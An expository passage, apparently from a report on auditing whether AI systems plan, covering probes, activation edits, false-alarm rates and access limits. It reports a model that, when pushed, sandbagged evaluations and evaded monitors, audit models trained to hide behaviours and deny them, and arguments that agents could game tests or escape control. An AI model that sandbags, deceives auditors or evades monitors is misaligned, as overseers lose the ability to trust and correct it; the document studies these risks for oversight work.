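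Even a successful patch does not show that the model needs the information at that position. Another experiment in *What's the plan?* stopped later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break. The model could still rhyme and lead up to the rhyme well, apparently by using the original rhyme word. Blocking the rhyme word alone also did little harm, but blocking both did a lot. Patching shows that the model normally uses the line break, but because it can get the same information from the rhyme word, a tester who blocked only the line break would wrongly conclude that the model did not use that position.

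The strength and completeness of an edit also matter. Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them, so their edit may have left part of the old rhyme in place. The averaged difference in *What's the plan?* includes whatever separates the two rhyme families, whether or not researchers can interpret it, so it is more complete but also more likely to change things besides the plan. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Jacopin found that feature edits redirected the rhyme, while six other methods, including steering with averaged differences and activation patching, failed. He now limits this conclusion to the methods and models he tested. It is unclear why steering worked in all 23 models in *What's the plan?* but failed here.

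The two measures of backward planning also set different thresholds. *What's the plan?* requires the words before the rhyme to lead to the right rhyme family more often than chance when the first line is removed. Hanna and Ameisen require the edited words to lead to the new rhyme more often than the original words do, while the model is still being steered towards that rhyme. Steering may produce the new rhyme after either set of words, which would hide a small amount of preparation. The test in *What's the plan?* is easier to pass and can count preparation that began only a word or two before the end. Both results are consistent with Qwen models preparing a little, mostly late in the line.

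### How narrow the test cases are

Rhyme is convenient for testers because they know in advance where the planned word will come and what it should sound like. A program can check the result with a pronunciation dictionary. Several endings usually fit the poem's subject, so an edit can replace one with another and the line will still make sense. Few other writing tasks have all these properties.

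The tests on articles and verbs look for planning only one word beyond the next. Their results also depend on the language and on what the model does well. In a Spanish version of Hanna and Ameisen's test, models had to choose between "el" and "la". Qwen-3 models had few features for the planned noun, and even the 14B model often failed to choose "la" when it was correct. In Chinese, certain nouns require particular measure words, much as English has "loaf" for bread. Editing the planned noun changed the measure word as intended in up to 52% of cases, but the test used only ten sentences.

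In longer texts, it is hard to find a planned word that affects what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model wrote the second animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually still wrote the original one. The sentences were also not tailored to a particular animal, since many animals could be "small" and "curious".

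Jacopin compared rhyme with factual recall. Steering changed the answer to a question about a capital from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%, and the attention heads that mattered most were different from those that recurred in the rhyme tests. But because the answer is the next word, with no words in between for the model to adapt, the task shows how a model chooses a word and doesn't test whether it prepares for a later one.

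Results on one task may also be weak evidence about another. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carried rhyme information contributed little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning is common in the training text and most reduces their errors. The 14B model they studied chooses "an" because it has already represented "accountant", but it seldom picks the earlier words in a line of verse to lead up to the rhyme. Testing it only on couplets would have missed the kind of planning it does with "an".

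## Using the tests as a pass-or-fail check on developers

Whether a system breaks a rule against planning depends heavily on the rule's wording. A rule could ban search that programmers write by hand, search that a network learns in training, or any plan that causally affects what the system does. The table shows how each version would treat three systems from the earlier experiments.

| System | Ban on hand-written search | Ban on learned search | Ban on any causally used plan |
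|---|---|---|---|
| DRC agent in Sokoban | Allowed | Depends on whether competing partial routes count | Banned |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing the "rabbit" couplet | Allowed | No evidence of a breach | Banned |
| Gemma-2-2B | Allowed | No evidence of a breach | No evidence of a breach on its couplet, probably banned for some coding tasks |

A ban on hand-written search is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can read the code. But a developer could easily get around it by training a network to copy a search program's choices, as with Leela's policy network, and releasing only the network.

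A ban on any causally used plan would prohibit much harmless behaviour. For example, Qwen-3 14B would violate it by representing "accountant" before writing "an". Cohen and colleagues were most concerned about a much narrower class of systems, reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. They also wanted strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. Probes can give some idea of how far ahead a plan reaches, but none of the three families of test measures how good the planning is.

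A ban on learned search comes closest to the developer's promise, but it is unclear what counts as learned search. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that all complex thought consists of many simple if-then steps, so the difference between heuristics and more systematic thinking is often not clearly defined. A workable rule would probably need examples as well as a definition, including a decision on whether the DRC agent counts.

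The rule would also have to name the tasks it covers. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models learn planning piecemeal, and Nainani and colleagues found no clear pattern in when Gemma-2-2B planned and when it improvised. An inspector can therefore report that a system planned on a certain task, but there may be no general answer to whether the system plans.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes basing regulation instead on how autonomously an agent operates. An inspector could judge much of this from records of what the agent did. But a promise about autonomy would differ from one about internal planning. An agent that worked alone for days by rules of thumb would count as highly autonomous, while one that searched thoroughly and then asked permission for every move might not.

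### What each test would need

Besides a fixed pass mark, a compliance test needs reference systems, meaning systems that are already known to plan or not to plan.

The thinking-step test has the fewest requirements, since it needs neither access to activations nor a guess about how the system represents plans. But its pass mark has to allow for chance. In Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' replication, about 9% of levels changed from failure to success, or the reverse, when the agent had extra steps. If the same share changed for an agent that gained nothing on average, chance alone would push it over a pass mark of a two-percentage-point gain about 15% of the time in a test with 200 levels, and less than 2% of the time with 1,000 levels.

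More levels would not remove the false alarms caused by useful computation without planning, such as DeepSeek V3's gain on equations. The thinking-step test is therefore suitable only for limited screening. A large gain is a reason to examine a system sooner, but a small gain should not clear it, because some planning systems cannot use the extra steps.

Probing requires, above all, a good guess about how the system represents plans. Du and Chung (2026) show how much this matters in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. They gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans, but withheld web access and the findings of Bush and colleagues. In a research environment called Station, the agents recovered on average 8.33 of the original study's 11 main findings. They did better at probing than at editing, and missed that the network plans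 from both ends of a route.

Other AI research systems with the same amount of experiment time recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. According to Du and Chung, these systems seem to have chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on, which undermined their later work. Even Station's result may overstate its ability, because the original study was already public and may have been in the AI models' training data, an advantage an inspector would not have with an unfamiliar system.

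A probe should pass only if it beats control probes by a set margin, because its raw score also depends on how predictable the actions are. The length of the decoded plan can also be misleading. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that predicts ten future moves of a language-model agent crossing a grid. Such a decoder may get later moves right by continuing the pattern of the earlier ones, even if the activations specify the full route only weakly.

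An inspector also can't assume that a probe that works well on one task will work on another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to distinguish lies from honest replies in four language models. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. With the most data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those other kinds, the probes for two models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes fit the training lies too closely.

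A probe that worked on Sokoban boxes or rhymes could fail in the same way on plans for writing software. The system may also never use the information the probe decodes. For these two reasons, a probe's result is supporting evidence at most.

Editing plans requires the same good guess and the deepest access to the system, but it comes closest to supporting a verdict. To meet the pass mark, an edit should change actions well after the next one, in the direction the edited plan predicts, and do so much more often than control edits of the same strength. If the system has a memory, it should also keep following a harmless new plan after the editing stops. A system that met these conditions on a named task would very probably be using a plan on that task. This could establish that a developer had broken a ban on causally used plans, but not a ban on search, because a system with a single plan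 and no search would respond in the same way.

| Test | Access | Main cause of false alarms | Systems covered | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps | Control over when the system computes and acts | Computation that helps without any planning | Recurrent agents; language models only loosely, through filler | Choosing which systems to examine first |
| Probes | Recorded activations and later behaviour | Future actions that are predictable, or stored but never used | Any network, if the inspector can guess how it represents plans | Supporting evidence |
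| Edits | Reading and changing activations | Edits that force the next action or work through a normally unused pathway | Any network, with the same guess; only the present move in agents without memory | A verdict that a system uses a plan on a named task, if the controls hold |

### How false alarms add up

Even a fairly accurate test can lead to unreliable accusations. In an invented example, an inspector tests 100 systems, 10 of which plan. The test is right 90% of the time, both for systems that plan and for systems that don't. It flags nine of the 10 planners and nine of the 90 others, so half of its 18 flags are wrong. It clears the other 82 systems, including one planner.

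The share of flags that are right is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of systems that plan, s is the share of planners that the test flags, and f is the share of non-planners that it flags. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 50%. If half of all systems planned, the same test would be right in 90% of its flags. If only one in 100 did, it would be right in about 8%.

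The wording of the rule also affects how much an inspector can trust a flag. If a ban on any causally used plan covers most capable language models, most flags will be right, though the rule may be too broad to be useful. Under a narrower ban on learned search, most flags could be wrong if such search is rare. Nobody knows how common causally used plans or learned search are. The test in the example would have to flag only 1% of the systems that don't plan for about nine out of ten of its flags to be right.

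The published studies do not give the numbers this calculation needs. Bush and colleagues report that an edit worked in 98.8% of attempts, all on different levels played by one agent. The figure does not show how many planning agents out of 100 the test would catch, or how many agents without plans would respond to the same edit. The 70% success rate for injected rhymes likewise comes from different poems by one model.

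Measuring a false-alarm rate takes many systems. Suppose an inspector tries a test on n systems that don't plan and gets no false alarms. If the true rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, the inspector would need 29 such systems, and to be 95% confident that it is below 1%, 299.

### Systems whose status is known

Nobody appears to have published a reference set of planning and non-planning systems. The DRC agent is the best candidate for the planning side, because researchers understand much of its mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of that mechanism in four more networks, but all five have the same design and play the same game. Even less is available for the non-planning side. Chung and colleagues treated IMPALA as a non-planner because of its design, without independent proof of how the trained agent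 worked.

Auditing researchers have built sets of this kind for other properties. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny having it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the most successful tool, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue.

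Because every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, these figures measure detection but not false alarms. They also depend on how the researchers made the models. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour, but it helped much less with models trained on demonstrations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar problem with models trained to be biased. Audits that relied on the models' outputs succeeded more often on models that openly used the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Similarly, reference planners with unusually tidy plans would make a test for planning look better than it is.

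Goyal, Cen and Ho show a better way to measure both kinds of error. To study whether an auditor can detect falsified responses, they trained 1,500 small classifiers and produced an honest and a falsified response to every query. They used about 1,050 classifiers to train the detector and tested it on about 240 others. A planning test would need the same separation, so that its error rates were measured on systems not used to design it.

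Researchers can also build networks whose algorithm they know. *Tracr* (2023) is a tool that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. This approach could produce three kinds of network that play the same moves in a simple game, one using a heuristic, one a single stored plan and one a search. A test used to enforce a ban on search must flag the third kind and clear the other two.

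*InterpBench* (2024) argues that networks made with *Tracr* are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. Its own networks are trained to follow a known algorithm, and their weights and activations stay close to those of ordinary trained networks. Nobody seems to have used either method to calibrate a test for planning.

Realistic non-planners would be the hardest networks in the set to obtain. A network that has no memory and receives only the squares next to the agent cannot plan a route across the board. It is certainly a non-planner, but a test that classifies it correctly has given only weak evidence of its reliability. Capable networks that had the opportunity to learn planning and did not would be more informative. To identify them, researchers would need either a full account of how each network works or the reliable test they are trying to calibrate.

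### Running the tests in sequence

Between probing and editing, Bush and colleagues examine how the decoded plan changes, looking for signs that the agent evaluates it. This step relies mainly on the researchers' interpretation of examples, so it would be hard to set a pass mark for it. An inspector could run the probes and then the edits, and flag a system only if both tests are positive.

In the invented example, suppose both tests are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. If the inspector flagged only the systems that both tests flagged, that would catch about eight of the 10 planners and wrongly flag about one of the 90 other systems. Nearly 90% of flags would be right, compared with 50% for one test, but the inspector would miss about two planners instead of one. Flagging a system whenever either test did would catch almost every planner but produce 17 false alarms.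 If both tests always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

These tests' errors are probably not independent. Bush and colleagues edited the agent with the same vectors their probes had learned, so if they were wrong about how it represents plans, both the probing and editing tests would miss the plan. Information spreading across the board can also cause false alarms in both the thinking-step test and the check for whether decoded plans improve over time.

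Bush and colleagues found that thinking-step gains correlate with probe scores, but this doesn't show whether the two tests make the same mistakes. Two good tests would agree on most systems simply because both detect planning. An inspector would have to check for shared mistakes separately among systems that plan and among systems that don't, which again requires a reference set.

Some errors do differ between tests. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but edits there had almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may collect information from the rhyme word without any later computation using it. In this case, an edit would catch the probe's false alarm. Probing and then editing should therefore be more reliable for reducing false alarms than for finding models that plan but were missed by the probe.

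An inspector could make the tests less dependent on each other by copying activations from a run in which the system followed a different plan, instead of editing with the probe's vectors. Other evidence could come from outside the network. For agreements between states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, some built into AI chips and some using external devices, so that the others could still work if one failed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for many kinds of claim, including claims about models and how developers build them. Staff could reveal that a developer wrote a search procedure or had its own evidence of learned planning, but they might not know whether a network had learned to search.

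### What inspectors can get access to

Outside inspectors seldom have the access that probes and edits require. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical external regulator as having black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. Deeper access depends on the cooperation of whoever holds the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access to include all activations, the weights and the network's design. It describes this access as highly limited at present, and notes that even black-box access is at the developer's discretion.

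The terms of a recent outside investigation were narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so an inspector under the same terms could not run even the thinking-step test on it.

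Developers resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Partial access might be a compromise, because nearly all the benefit in the lie-detection experiment came from the hidden layer closest to the output. Access to that layer raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not make up for a lack of access. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no hidden layer, compared with 0.92 with 100 examples and one hidden layer.

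The last layer would probably be a poor place to test for planning. The clearest signs of preparation in Leela and Gemma-3-27B came from the middle layers, and layers near the output may show mainly what the system is about to do. An inspector would therefore need access to the middle layers and the right to edit them.

A developer could instead run the tests itself and send the results, but the inspector would have to be sure that the results came from the system in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats confirming this, checking a declared model's properties, and searching for undeclared systems as three separate tasks. In the experiment with falsified responses, the developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction could do no better than guess. Access to all the hidden layers raised the average score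 from 0.5 to about 0.7, but the networks were very small.

Goyal, Cen and Ho describe a choice between a few evaluators embedded at a company, with deep access, and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Only the embedded evaluators would have enough access to use probes and edit plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of an AI inspector, trusted by both sides, that could examine a model and report only the verdict, without exposing the model. This depends on progress in AI that may not come. In Du and Chung's Sokoban experiment, the AI agents were worse at editing plans than at finding them with probes, so such an inspector might at first be least reliable at editing plans, the test that comes closest to a verdict.

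## Why passing the tests does not show that a system never plans

A promise never to build systems that plan by search covers everything a system might do. One convincing edit on one task can show that a system uses a plan, but a test that finds nothing shows only that certain probes and edits found no plan on certain inputs.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for planned rhymes at the line break in four open language models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. He examined every feature active there, steered the activations while the models wrote whole lines, and copied in activations from poems with a different rhyme. None of these tests found a plan. He writes that he did "not recover" one and avoids the word "refute", because his method would have missed a plan stored in features it never picked out. The method favours features that directly promote a word in the output,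 so it could easily miss features that represent the word without promoting it.

This negative result is more informative than most because the steering clearly had an effect and Jacopin gives a detection limit. The injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the steering did not change the rhyme. Copying the activations changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. The experiment could detect only effects on at least about 1.4% of lines, so it would have missed a weaker effect.

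### Plans in a form the inspector does not expect

A network can store a plan that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose it records its next turn in two activations, h₁ and h₂, each either 1 or −1. It will turn left if they are equal and right if they differ. A linear probe has to separate the two answers with a straight line, but no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The probe can therefore get at most three of the four combinations right. Later layers could still use the plan, for instance by computing h₁ × h₂, which is 1 for left and −1 for right.

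A larger probe could read this plan. But as Hewitt and Liang found, larger probes can also learn answers the network does not represent, so using one reduces false passes but increases false alarms.

Even a probe that can read the plan's form may be trained to detect the wrong information. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent, changing its next target had far less effect than changing the directions of the boxes. Someone who had tested only targets would have had little reason to suspect a plan. In Sokoban, there is a short list of obvious things to try. A system that writes software might plan in terms of functions, files, tests or something that people have no name for, so a few failed guesses would be little evidence against the other possibilities.

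### Planning on only some inputs

A system may also plan on some inputs and not on others. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B could switch between planning and improvising even from one token to the next. A pass also applies only to the model tested. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models of the same family, so a small model's pass does not show that a larger one would pass.

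Testing more inputs lowers the chance of missing planning that occurs on only some of them. If a system plans on a share p of inputs of some kind, the chance that it plans on none of n random inputs of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so an inspector who finds no planning on 300 random inputs can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The table gives the same bound for other sample sizes.

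| Random inputs tested, none with planning | Upper bound on the rate of planning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A system that plans on at most 1% of requests may still plan a lot. If it handles a million requests a day, it could plan on up to 10,000 of them.

The table also assumes that the test never misses a plan. If the test detects only a share s of the cases in which the system plans, 300 clean results bound s × p rather than p. The true rate could be as high as 2% if the test detects half of those cases, or 10% if it detects a tenth. If it can't detect the plans at all, the results set no bound on p. Nobody has measured s for the tests in this field, which is one reason Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had improvised the poems in which they found no planned word.

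The bound also applies only to inputs of the kind the inspector sampled. A bound calculated from 300 couplets does not apply to computer code, and a sample of 300 ordinary requests may include very few that are difficult enough to require planning. An inspector can sample difficult inputs separately and calculate a bound for them, but must first know which inputs are difficult for the system.

### Components that compensate for an edit

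An edit may have little effect because the rest of the network makes up for it. Researchers call this self-repair and usually study it with ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or the value from an unrelated input.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the attention layers of a 7-billion-weight language model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. When they removed one layer's contribution, a later attention layer often contributed more, and later blocks of neurons that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

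Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the right word's score with how much that score falls when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. An inspector who required a fall of at least 0.4 would wrongly dismiss the head. This is hard to correct for because the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

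Self-repair sometimes hides almost the whole effect of an ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) discuss the "Mary and John" task, in which GPT-2 Small has to predict the name of the person who received the drink. Three attention heads help write the right name, but ablating all three lowers its lead over the wrong name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component while the main heads are working.

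They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. This method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. However, it requires knowing the main components in advance, so an inspector who has found no plan cannot use it.

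Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components do not switch on after an ablation but are at work all along. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. They found that a later component r typically contributes

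Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣ × λ

to the original verdict, where ownᵣ and γᵣ are fixed numbers. If γᵣ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which works against the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γᵣ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

Suppose a counterweight has ownᵣ = 0.5 and γᵣ = −2. Normally it contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which counts against the verdict. Removing the signal raises its contribution to 0.5. This 2-point increase looks like a response that compensates for the edit, but it occurs only because the signal no longer lowers the component's contribution. Reversing the signal raises the contribution to 2.5 in favour of the original verdict. Counterweights could therefore weaken both edits that remove a plan and edits that insert a different one.

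If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is more predictable than Rushing and Nanda thought. An inspector could make the same edit at several strengths and estimate how much of its effect the counterweights hide. But the formula holds only while the signal stays within its normal range, and many of the edits to planned rhymes pushed it far outside that range.

None of these four studies tested planning. The closest evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B, which rhymed badly only when researchers blocked both the line break and the original rhyme word. If a plan can affect the output by two routes, any test that blocks one route at a time could miss it.

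### Plans outside the network

A system can also plan without storing the plan in the network's activations. Tests on Leela's network alone, for example, would miss the hand-written search that normally runs with it. Developers can build a similar loop around a language model. The software could prompt the model for ten ways to do a task, have it score each one and then carry out the best. A test might find no internal planning behind any single answer, but the whole system would still be planning by search.

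The plan may also be in the text that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model can list several options, work out their consequences and choose one in writing, while its activations at any moment represent little more than the next few words. If the text accurately reflected how the model chose, an inspector could read the plan there.

However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) says that the model's monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks.

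OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the problem may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning. The evidence does not show that Astra hides plans in normal use, but it means an inspector should not conclude that the model had no plan just because its reasoning text doesn't contain one. OpenAI also calls for auditing methods that go beyond the text.

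Pressure on a developer or a training process to pass any of these tests may also make that test a less reliable measure of internal planning.

### Claims that a developer could support

A developer may not need to prove that a system never plans. It could make a narrower claim, such as that a particular version showed no planning on 3,000 random inputs from a fixed set of tasks, using tests that detect at least 80% of plans in comparable systems. By the arithmetic above, this would put the rate of planning on those tasks below about 0.125%. That could be enough for a system that sorts insurance forms, if other software stops people from using it for anything else. It would be of little use for a general assistant, because its users choose the tasks.

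Limits set by the network's design could support a broader claim, because they apply to every input. Some plans take many steps to work out, each depending on the one before, and a network cannot perform more sequential steps than its layers allow. DRC(3,3) runs nine layers per move. Since each layer can extend a route by about one square, the network can add only about nine squares at each end of a route before it has to move.

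Memory weakens this limit, since the same agent has run 54 layers in sequence by its sixth move. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their major findings also hold for DRC(1,1), which runs only one layer per move. A network limited to few sequential steps could also still compare many short plans in parallel, and Leela's 15 layers were enough for signs of look-ahead several moves deep. Jacopin has suggested that a language model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme early, but this hypothesis rests on a comparison of two models.

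For a language model, writing text has the same effect as memory. A model with 60 layers can run only 60 in sequence for one token, but up to 60,000 while it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, because each new token goes back in at the first layer. A design known as a looped transformer also removes the simple limit for a single token. It runs a block of layers several times without writing anything in between. If a model has L layers and runs a block of b of them r times, it performs

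L + (r − 1) × b

layers in sequence. With 60 layers and a block of 20 that runs four times, the total is 120.

OpenAI used this method for part of Astra, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. To rely on such a limit, an inspector would need to know the maximum number of loops as well as the number of layers. Even then, the inspector could rule out only plans that need more sequential steps than the layers and loops allow, and nobody has established how many steps most kinds of planning need.

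An inspector can also examine the surrounding code and the training records. The code would reveal any loop that generates and scores plans. The training records would show whether the developer rewarded the system for results many steps later, or trained it to copy the choices of a search program, as with Leela. Inspectors can gather this evidence without finding the right probe, but it doesn't establish what the network learned. The DRC agent learned to plan even though its training involved no planner. The evidence is mainly useful for deciding which systems need closer testing.

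### Rules for systems that nobody can test safely

In an April 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen and colleagues propose rules that don't depend on finding a plan inside a network. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. Because the definition refers to what the algorithm was designed to do, a regulator could apply it by looking at how a developer built and trained a system, without decoding its activations. The proposal includes a ban, controls on resources and mandatory reporting.

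They doubt that tests can safely and reliably show whether a capable planner would try to escape human control. A realistic test would have to give the agent a chance to escape, and the agent might succeed. Testers could simulate the chance instead, but an agent that recognised the simulation would have a reason to behave well until people put it to use. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a think tank, Cohen said that such tests could work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail as soon as an agent recognised them as tests. OpenAI's finding that Astra can underperform undetected when pushed to do so makes this worry more concrete, although following an instruction to deceive is different from deciding to deceive.

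Probes and edits are less exposed to this problem, because they do not rely only on what a system chooses to do. But even a perfect test for planning could not show whether a planner would try to escape. It could help to identify the systems that the rule covers, but it could not show that any of them is safe.

In the interview, Cohen said that the rule should apply only above a certain level of capability, which would leave out a small Sokoban agent. Regulators would list the dangerous capabilities that suggest an agent could escape control, then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training would produce them. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He accepts that the rule would stop some harmless systems and doubts that anyone can draw a very precise boundary. He thinks the rule should be relaxed once researchers know how to show that such agents are safe. Until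 then, uncertainty would count against the developer, rather than in the developer's favour as it usually does under a pass-or-fail test.

Later proposals take other approaches to the problem. Osogami proposes regulating autonomy instead of planning, in response to the same concern about catastrophic risks. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) agrees that evaluations are likely to become uninformative if they ignore how strategically AI systems may behave. It would keep testing, but use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, to design the tests and examine safety arguments that rely on them.
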